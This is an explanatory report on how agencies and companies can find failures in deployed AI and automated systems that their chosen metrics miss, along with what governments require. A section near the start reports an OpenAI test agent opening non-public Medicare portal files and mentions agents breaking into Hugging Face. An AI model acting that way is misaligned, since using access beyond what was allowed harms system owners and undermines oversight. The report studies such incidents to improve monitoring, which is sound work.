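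In August 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency moved fraud decisions from its computer system to trained staff. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The unemployment agency's director, Dale (2023), told the state auditor that work began in 2022 on a $78 million replacement for the whole computer system.

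### The OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI tested an AI agent internally by asking it to research public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The files included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Documents the government later gave to parliament show how long the news took to reach officials. The dates below, in Australian time, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

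| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirms that the portal has a security weakness | 88 |
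| September 19 | The prime minister's office has learned of the incident | 92 |

About two-thirds of the time before the email passed without OpenAI knowing what had happened, and the other third passed after it knew. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox only once a day and it attracted hoaxes, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports. (The extra day in that headline arises because it was still June 18 in the United States when the agent opened the files.)

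OpenAI found the incident by searching billions of past agent test and training runs for unintended behavior. The records had existed since June, so the company could have detected the problem much earlier if it had been examining them as they arrived. Services Australia owned the portal but learned of the incident from OpenAI's email.

OpenAI foresaw this kind of failure but did not measure it. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, which exist because the company knows that a model may do things it should not. The month between discovery and notification was a separate problem. OpenAI was already investigating the evidence, but the people who ran the portal could not protect it because they did not know about the failure.

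OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He credited this with a much faster warning to the state of New South Wales, which OpenAI notified within 48 hours of another improper access (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir*, 2026). The faster warning is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the company and rests on one case. Such an alarm also depends on how well staff have defined what the model should be doing.

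Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It found no similar cases on Australian sites. The Australian government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

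### The failures that nobody publishes

These failures are publicly known only because someone found them and made them public, and both steps favor certain kinds of failure. A very large number of people could see GPT-4o's flattery in its answers, and OpenAI recognized it within days. An Amsterdam parent could not have known that the city's model wrongly flagged parents more often, because one application cannot reveal a difference between groups. That bias was discovered because journalists requested the data and the city cooperated. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year trying to obtain similar material.

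Organizations that never look for failures have none to disclose. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Counting published failures would therefore make Amsterdam look worse than a city that ran no tests and kept its records closed.

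Publicity also distorts the record by making monitoring look less effective than it is. When a monitor detects a fault within minutes and an engineer repairs it, there is usually no reason to write about it. Suppose an organization has 100 failures. Its monitors find 60, which staff repair without publicizing them. Users and employees find another 25, five of which become public, and nobody finds the remaining 15. Monitors missed all five published failures, but only 40 of the 100 that occurred.

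Internal incident logs give a better estimate, because they include the failures that monitors caught. Cloud-computing companies often record whether a monitor, a customer or an employee first noticed each incident. In the invented example, such a log would contain 85 failures, of which monitors caught 60, or 71%. This is much closer to the true figure of 60%, but still too high, because the log leaves out the 15 failures that nobody found.

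A detection rate from cloud services would probably overstate how often monitoring detects an AI system's wrong decisions. Ordinary software monitoring can detect the slow or failed requests that many cloud incidents cause, but not a wrong risk score. The cloud rate would be most relevant to crashes, delays and missing data, and less relevant to faults like Anthropic's, in which servers kept responding but sometimes gave worse answers. It would have little bearing on MiDAS, whose wage calculation ran as designed, or on a bias that appears only when somebody compares groups.

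An agency could log who first noticed each failure and how long it had lasted. If claimants or journalists repeatedly notice problems before the agency's monitors do, the monitors are probably also missing failures that outsiders cannot see. An empty log would be harder to interpret. In Michigan, such a log might have had few entries in 2014 because many of the people the state accused did not receive proper notice.

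## How to look for failures that no metric covers

An agency has to collect information its monitors don't use to find the failures they miss. It can read whole case files, study complaints and appeals, bring in outside auditors, or handle some cases without the AI system and compare the results. Much of the best evidence on these methods comes from hospitals, where researchers have checked how many patient harms each method finds.

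### Reading complete case records

In an open-ended review, a reviewer asks whether anything went wrong for a particular person, whereas a random audit like DWP's answers a fixed question, such as whether a claim contains an error. The fictional benefits agency would give the reviewer the original form, the converted data, the model's score, the caseworker's notes, the letters and a log of payments and calls. The reviewer could then find that the form's second page is missing from the converted data, or that a letter omits the appeal deadline. The reviewer writes a short description of anything odd.

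*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a review of 20 randomly chosen patient records a month at the university hospital in Linköping, Sweden, from 2009 to 2012. Two nurses spent up to 20 minutes checking each record against a standard list of signs of harm, then made the final decision with a doctor. In 960 records they found 271 harms, affecting 20.5% of the patients. The hospital's voluntary reporting system contained only 17 of these harms, or 6.3%, although it received nearly 25,000 reports in the same period.

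Random reading is poor at finding rare failures. If a failure affects a share p of cases, the chance that it appears at least once in n randomly chosen records is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure that affects one case in 1,000 has a 39% chance of appearing in 500 records. The agency would need to read about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If it read 500 records and found nothing wrong, a failure could still affect up to about 0.6% of claims, or 60 a month.

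The reader also has to recognize the failure. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of reviewing the same 350 records of orthopedic patients. One team's nurse read each record in full with 18 broad criteria in mind. The other team's nurse looked for 53 mostly narrow warning signs and read only the relevant parts. Together, the teams eventually identified 160 harms. Before they compared results, the team that read the full records had found 151 (94%), and the team that looked for warning signs had found 99 (62%).

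Full reading was also faster, with a median of three minutes per record, compared with eight for the trigger list. But the nurse who read in full already knew orthopedics and the hospital's record system, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The table shows how a 62% chance of recognizing each instance would affect the search for a one-in-1,000 failure.

| Records read | Chance that the failure appears | Chance that the reader finds it |
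|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 46% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 95% |

These figures apply only if the reader has a separate chance of noticing each instance. A reader who doesn't know that the letters should contain an appeal deadline will miss every faulty letter, however many they read. In that case, adding a second reader with different knowledge, such as a welfare adviser, might help more than reading another 1,000 records. Even trained readers sometimes disagree. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review of trigger-based reading in which agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.65.

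### Complaints, appeals and staff reports

Complaints can come from anyone in the caseload, so they can reveal a rare failure that a random sample would probably miss. Collecting them takes little extra work, since the law already requires many agencies to offer appeals. But somebody has to read them, because a monthly count won't show that ten complaints about different decisions all mention a missing page.

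Most people who have a reason to complain don't. For Healthwatch's *A pain to complain* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,650 adults in England who had experienced poor care from the National Health Service (NHS) in the past year. Of these, 56% took no action and only 9% made a formal complaint. Among those who did not complain, 34% thought the NHS wouldn't use the complaint to improve services, and 30% thought it wouldn't consider their concern serious enough.

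Appeals are similarly rare. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) reports that DWP made 4.2 million initial decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a UK disability benefit, between 2013 and September 2020. Claimants filed 379,630 appeals, about 9% of that number, and won 67% of those that reached a hearing. In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for people in the public Medicare program. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

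If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 9.3% of the refusals were wrong (0.115 × 0.807). The true share could be much higher, because nobody re-examined the 88.5% of refusals that patients did not appeal. It could also be slightly lower, because some appeals may have succeeded on new evidence. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives more recent appeal success rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% for plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces. None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that didn't.

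Telling people about their right to appeal may not be enough to get them to use it. *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* (2021) draws on interviews with 28 welfare recipients who had lost benefits for breaking work rules. Nearly all thought the penalty was wrong and knew they could appeal. Vicki Lens, a social work researcher at Columbia University, interviewed 59 people in New York whose benefits the authorities had cut or stopped. Whether they appealed depended on how staff had treated them, how they dealt with powerlessness and stigma, and whom they knew.

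Successful appeals can also misrepresent who is affected. *Rationing by Inconvenience* found that patients who underestimated the success rate of insurance appeals were less likely to appeal. Among patients who did appeal, Black Medicaid patients and people in worse health were less likely to win. People who gain from a mistake, such as overpaid claimants, have little reason to report it.

City complaint lines have the same problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) points out that researchers rarely observe an incident that nobody reports, so a neighborhood with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. Duplicate reports help distinguish these explanations. Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it exists, and how quickly others report it shows how readily people in that area report problems. *Scaling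 the Queue* (2026) describes how Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied this idea to more than a million reports from New York and Chicago and found large socioeconomic differences in reporting speed, even for similar incidents.

The benefits agency could do something similar after it discovers a faulty letter, because it knows who received the letter. Suppose the letter went to 400 people in a city and 400 in the countryside, and 20 people complained in the city but four in the countryside. Each complaint represented 20 affected people in the city and 100 in the countryside. On a map of complaints, the problem would have appeared to be mainly in the city.

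Caseworkers can report, often on the same day, strange scores or near misses that claimants never see. The Linköping results suggest that staff reports still miss most harms, and the Estonian study cites a review estimating that such reports catch about 4% of them. One reason is that staff may not consider an event a failure.

### Independent audits and shared incident databases

An outside auditor can apply a different definition of failure. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018, then checked whether hospitals had recorded the harms it found. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that of 266 harms, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems and another 16% were unclear. Staff had not considered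 the event to be harm in 46% of the missing cases.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. An auditor who adopted the hospitals' definitions would have missed the same events. A benefits agency should therefore give auditors its existing metrics, but also let them choose some of their own questions and speak to claimants. Audits can be slow. HHS OIG did not publish its findings on how often harm occurred until 2022, more than three years after the patients had left the hospital.

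The OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run a shared database of AI incidents from many organizations. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria, and a participant in their workshops said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Mandatory reporting doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals reported only five of the 15 harms in their records that they were required to report to outside authorities.

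These databases are therefore a poor way to estimate how common a failure is, but an agency can use them to decide what to check in its own system. After reading about Michigan's fraud accusations, for example, it could spend a few hours checking whether its system averages people's income over a quarter.

### Algorithms that search for subgroups

Software can search for groups whose results nobody thought to calculate separately. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes algorithms that take a trained model and a set of cases with known answers, then look for coherent groups in which the model makes many errors. Coherence matters because a random selection of the model's mistakes has a 100% error rate but may have nothing else in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) sets this condition for a group:

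average loss in the group > average loss overall + ε

Here ε is the minimum excess that counts. The search needs cases from outside the training data, because a deep learning model often fits that data almost perfectly and so makes few mistakes on it.

Suppose the agency has audited 1,000 randomly chosen claims, including 40 from people whose employers pay them every four weeks. The model is wrong about 16 of those 40, when its usual error rate would produce four or five mistakes. An algorithm could find this group if the data include pay dates, but not a group defined by something the agency doesn't record, such as difficulty reading the form.

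The results can also mislead. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) gives the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. An algorithm that selects only the other 10% would make the model appear wrong about all such pictures. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), models that do badly on a discovered group often do not do badly on the complete group it seems to represent. The agency should therefore describe the suspected group in words, collect all the claims that fit, and calculate the error rate on a new sample.

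Researchers usually test these algorithms on error groups they already know. One measure in *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten cases most likely to belong to each discovered group and counts how many belong to a known group. A high score is only weak evidence that an algorithm can find groups nobody has thought of, and the same limit applies to monitors tested on planted faults.

### Clustering usage records

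Clustering groups similar records, even when no one knows the right answers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, also called Clio, that Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models. A language model summarizes each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and a language model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts then browse the groups, from broad subjects down to narrow ones. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio matched the correct category 94% of the time. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, not counting the analysts' time.

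Clio revealed a network of accounts that were generating keywords to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also revealed mistakes by the company's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings and the flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice and discussions of monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because the comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, it can't reveal a problem that both the model and the classifiers miss.

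Clio is unsuitable for finding rare failures because a single extreme case doesn't form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent. Clio analyzes conversations, so it doesn't show what people did with the answers.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use the tool, now named Anthropic Insights. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each analyzed about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that the Stanford team found people delegating consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, a higher share than earlier research had suggested. But a poorly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and the error was hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions that had worked well on a public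 dataset failed on the Claude conversations.

A benefits agency could cluster the notes from its phone calls and might notice more callers asking how to appeal. If the law allows staff to read the notes, they can check a few from each cluster to see whether its description is accurate.

### Comparing cases handled with and without the AI system

Suppose the agency randomly assigns 10% of claims to caseworkers who decide without the model, and handles the rest as usual. It then compares outcomes in the two groups, including payment delays, successful appeals, rent arrears and abandoned claims. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the model or how staff use it. The agency doesn't need to know the cause in advance. Seasonal changes and new laws affect both groups, so they are less likely to cause a false alarm than in a comparison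 with last year.

If 4% of claimants abandon their claims when the agency uses the model and 3% do when it doesn't, the agency needs about 3,000 claims in the comparison group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 claims a month, that takes three months, plus the time it takes for people to abandon their claims. A rarer harm would take much longer to detect.

The agency would also have to review the comparison group without the model, so it would probably miss more errors in that group. It would not miss more if the model turned out to be no better than caseworkers, as in Amsterdam's pilot.

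A comparison group cannot reveal harm that affects everyone equally. If both groups receive letters from the same faulty template, appeal rates will fall in both. People too frightened to claim won't be in either group. The agency still has to choose which outcomes to record, although a broad outcome such as rent arrears can reveal many different faults.

### Structured hazard analysis

Engineers use structured hazard analysis to find possible failures before they happen. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists each part of a system, the ways it could fail, and the consequences of each failure. System-theoretic process analysis starts with the actions that control a process. The team asks what would happen if each action were missing, harmful, badly timed, stopped too soon, or continued too long.

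One such action for the benefits agency is sending a decision letter. The letter might not go out, might omit the right to appeal, or might arrive after the appeal deadline. Caseworkers, software staff and someone who advises claimants could spend a few days listing such hazards and proposing a safeguard or test for each.

The team should repeat the relevant part of the analysis whenever the system changes. When Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround in August 2025, they could have found the hidden compiler fault by asking what else the workaround might be preventing. Asking who might be harmed could have prompted Amsterdam to check its results for parents. These hazards are easier to see in hindsight, and a team can list only the hazards it imagines. It is also hard to measure how well the method works, because a team can't count the failures it prevents.

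### Privacy limits on reading records

Benefit files can contain medical details, debts and family disputes. Data protection laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation require a lawful basis for using personal data and limit its use to what is necessary for the purpose. An agency can restrict reading to a few trained staff, log their access and remove details they don't need. But removing details can hide a failure. If the system has merged the files of two people with the same name, a reader who sees no names or dates of birth may not notice.

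Sharing records with outsiders is harder. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that activity logs may contain personal data that an organization can't legally share without consent. Times and other details in an incident report can identify someone even if the report gives no name.

Automated summaries reduce this exposure but also hide small groups. In ordinary use, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and it treats information that identifies a village of 100 people as private. A failure confined to such a village would not appear. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a small number of authorized staff link results to individual accounts.

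For the outside studies, Anthropic staff reviewed every group before sharing the results, and Imperial College London ran a privacy audit. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz found in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that such privacy filters can leak personal information, and they doubt that the audit rules this out.

### Choosing a combination of methods

The ratings below are rough estimates for an agency the size of the fictional one.

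| Method | Cost | Delay | Failures it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading random records | High for rare failures | Weeks | Fairly common faults visible in the file |
| Complaints and appeals | Low to collect, moderate to read | Weeks to months | Harm that people notice and are willing to contest |
| Staff reports | Low | Days | Near misses and odd results that staff recognize |
| Independent audits | High | Months to years | Failures outside the agency's own definitions |
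| Incident databases | Low | Until another organization's failure becomes public | Faults that have already occurred elsewhere |
| Subgroup search | Low with existing outcome labels, high without | Days after labels arrive | Frequent errors in groups that the data can describe |
| Clustering | Low to run, moderate to interpret | Days | Patterns across many similar records |
| Comparison group | High | Months | Differences in outcomes, whatever the cause |
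| Hazard analysis | Moderate | None if done before launch | Failures that have not happened yet |

One method may miss a harm that another finds, as *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* notes about hospitals, so moderate use of several methods is usually better than heavy use of one. An agency with little money could start by reading all its complaints and 40 random files a month. At 20 minutes each, the files would take about 13 hours. A failure that affects one claim in 100 would have a 33% chance of appearing in the first month's files and a 91% chance of appearing within six months. For rarer failures, the agency would depend mostly on complaints and hazard analysis.

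### Turning a discovery into a new metric

Suppose a reader finds a letter with no appeal deadline. The agency first searches its other letters to find out when the fault began and whom it affected, then sends corrections and gives people more time to appeal. Next, it sets up a monitor, a program that checks every letter for a deadline before it is mailed. The baseline is 100%, so a single missing deadline triggers an alert, and a named manager has to stop the mailing. The agency can test whether the program works by running it on the old faulty letters.

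The program would still approve a letter whose deadline had already passed. The agency could require a date at least a month away, but the letter might still give the wrong address for appeals. Each new metric also needs maintenance and can add false alarms.

In hospitals, even a long trigger list can miss many harms. The list in the Swedish comparison had 53 entries, including one for any complication after surgery, but the team that used it initially found only 62% of the known harms. Discovering a failure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will add a metric for it. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harms they recorded and made improvements after even fewer, although some increased their monitoring for similar events.

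An agency can roughly estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered by comparing the results of two detection methods. Suppose reading records has revealed 20 kinds, complaints have revealed 15, and ten appear on both lists, so the agency knows of 25. Complaints revealed half of the kinds found by reading records. If they also revealed half of all kinds, there are 30 in total and five remain unknown. The number unknown is probably higher, because a failure that is easy to see in a file is often easy for the claimant to notice too, and some failures are hidden from both the reader and the claimant.

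## What governments require of agencies after deployment

Some governments now require their agencies to watch for unforeseen problems as well as track chosen metrics. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set these requirements in two memoranda issued on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it.

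### Which federal uses are high-impact

The minimum risk practices in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the output serves as such a basis, including diagnosing patients, deciding whether someone keeps a benefit and detecting fraud against government services. If the fictional benefits agency were federal, its model would probably be presumed high-impact. An official could still exempt it by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the flags are not a principal basis for any decision.

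Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the official can't show that this use isn't high-impact just by arguing that caseworkers check every flagged claim. That argument is also weaker for the 8,300 unflagged claims, which the agency pays based on the score alone.

The two memoranda word the definition differently. M-25-21 uses "a principal basis" for a decision, while a footnote in M-25-22 uses "the primary basis". A score that is one of two main reasons for a refusal could meet the M-25-21 definition but not the one in M-25-22. The footnote cites M-25-21 for the meaning, so its broader wording presumably applies.

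M-25-21 doesn't cover systems that only follow rules written by people. It would not have applied to Michigan's MiDAS anyway, because MiDAS was a state system. But a federal system that averaged wages by a fixed rule could wrongly accuse thousands of people without being subject to the memorandum's minimum practices.

### The minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment
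- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews and the official accepting the risk signs
- monitor performance and adverse impacts
- train the staff who act on the output
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the system.

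Section 4(b)(iii) requires agencies to conduct testing and periodic human review, "where feasible", to identify adverse impacts on the system's performance and security, including possible violations of privacy and civil rights law. Monitoring must be "designed to detect unforeseen circumstances", changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its context or data.

This duty requires more than measuring against metrics set in advance, but OMB does not specify how to fulfill it. M-25-21 sets no sample size or frequency and does not require agencies to collect outcome labels. The fictional agency could monitor changes in its claimants' incomes and argue that the monitor detects unforeseen circumstances, but it would miss the new savings rule. Under a stricter interpretation of "periodic human review", staff would read complete case files.

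Appeals and feedback are more likely to reveal a failure that nobody thought to measure, such as a letter without an appeal deadline. OMB suggests several ways to collect feedback, including public hearings and a form with an open-ended question. It does not require agencies to look for patterns in appeal results, although doing so could have exposed Michigan's false accusations sooner. OMB also states that its memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whose agency ignored these duties would have to rely on other laws.

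### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. Agencies also need a plan to suspend any high-impact system that performs below an appropriate level, and they must permanently stop using it if they cannot reduce the risk enough. OMB lets each agency decide what level is appropriate.

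Because stopping the use of an AI system can also do harm, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system if applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

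Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them, but agencies must still follow the practices "where practicable". People must be able to opt out when possible. OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months. A pilot can be the best time to monitor a system. Amsterdam measured results during its pilot and discovered that its model's bias had reversed.

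### Monitoring terms in contracts

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals from about the same time. These contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency has to use test data it has defined itself. The data should resemble real cases and be kept from the vendor, which could otherwise tune its model to the test.

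The terms on updates are weaker. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. It also tells them to consider requiring notice of new features. An agency could follow every mandatory term and still not learn about an update until its queue of flagged claims grows.

### Australia, Canada and the European Union

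In Australia's technical standard for government AI, Statement 37 recommends that agencies define alert thresholds, decide who receives each alert and prepare a guide to which part of the system to update. Statement 38 is worded as mandatory, and its criterion 130 requires agencies to monitor performance and drift "as per pre-defined metrics".

Criterion 135 also requires agencies to monitor for unintended consequences. This typically includes giving people ways to report problems and contest outcomes, tracing how staff use the outputs, and checking whether certain groups are not using the system. This last check could reveal people who have been too frightened to claim. The standard also suggests interviewing users and watching them work, because surveys may reveal less.

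Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, partly to guard against unintended ones. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them.

The EU's AI Act divides monitoring between the agency and the system's provider. Article 26 requires an agency using a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life, including any that agencies supply. An agency that only follows the instructions may therefore check only what the provider anticipated, which for a scoring model is unlikely to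 include the agency's letters.

| | Measurement | Channels for unanticipated failures |
|---|---|---|
| United States, M-25-21 | Testing and periodic human review, with metrics left to the agency | Appeals and public feedback, where appropriate |
| Australia, statement 38 | Performance and drift against pre-defined metrics | Feedback, contested outcomes and a search for missing groups |
| Canada, directive | Scheduled monitoring of outcomes | Existing ways to challenge a decision |
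| EU, Articles 26 and 72 | Monitoring under the provider's instructions and the provider's own plan | Reports from agencies to providers and regulators |

Other articles of the EU act let people complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, request an explanation. The high-risk duties have not yet begun. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as assessing eligibility for benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

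### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers US government technology, asked 28 federal agencies how they had prepared for OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares their answers with their AI inventories, the public lists of AI uses that most agencies must update at least once a year.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
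|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and no active use that broke the rules |
| NASA | Had one high-impact use, with monitoring protocols unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use and listed no appeal process for the other two |
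| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update |

A completed inventory field shows only that someone wrote an entry about monitoring. Evidence of monitoring would include test dates, results and any changes that followed. Official statements can be more reassuring than the inventory entries. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's high-impact use had the proper guardrails, while its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress.

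Reclassification isn't necessarily evasion. The two uses that Energy downgraded were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, at a national laboratory. A tool like that might never be a principal basis for a decision about anyone. But the department's records are hard to interpret. It had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos even though it listed the tool as not high-impact, and so should not have needed a waiver.

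Compliance plans are even weaker evidence, because they describe preparations. The plans FedScoop examined include an impact assessment form at Labor and a working group on high-impact AI at Energy. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights nonprofit, summarized the first year under M-25-21 as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

### Homeland Security's late inventory

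The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. DHS has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes that make the department's monitoring harder to check. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had previously written about safeguards.

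Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tool back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which were all marked "in-progress". The public therefore has no evidence that ICE completed those safeguards, and the tool may now be exempt from most of them because it is a pilot. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool had been in use since June 2025, though the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

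The department did improve some entries. It reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

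DHS also revised its internal AI policy in September. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reports that the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in it, including a prohibition. Critics object that these waivers have no expiration date and require no public notice. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that a waiver must be consistent with law and governmentwide policy, so the officer cannot use one to bypass M-25-21, which has its own conditions for waivers.

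### How much depends on the label

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's data, lists 445 high-impact uses and 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Agencies therefore exempted about a fifth of these 555 uses.

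FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that high-impact uses make up 59% of the AI inventory at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, but only two of nearly 450 uses at Health and Human Services. Departments do different work, so the gap does not prove that any of them mislabeled its systems. But Health and Human Services had also removed the stricter label from a tool that analyzes data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families.

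An agency may report no high-impact uses because it has not looked for them properly. The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported none in April. In September, its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general considered a pilot for detecting pandemic loan fraud high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency had also left the pilot out of its inventory. The SBA later accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

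Human review is the usual reason an AI use is not labeled high-impact. In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that this applies only if an official independently examines the applicant's record before deciding. If officials just approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact.

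The right label can therefore change without anyone altering the software. Suppose recruiters open every résumé at first but, as applications pile up, begin to accept the AI summaries without opening the résumés. The use has become high-impact, but the agency may not notice because it did not have to monitor a use with the lower label. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that DHS avoids the stricter category by pointing to human review and that this defense is fallacious. An agency could test a claim of human review by recording how often staff open the underlying file and how often they overrule the AI.

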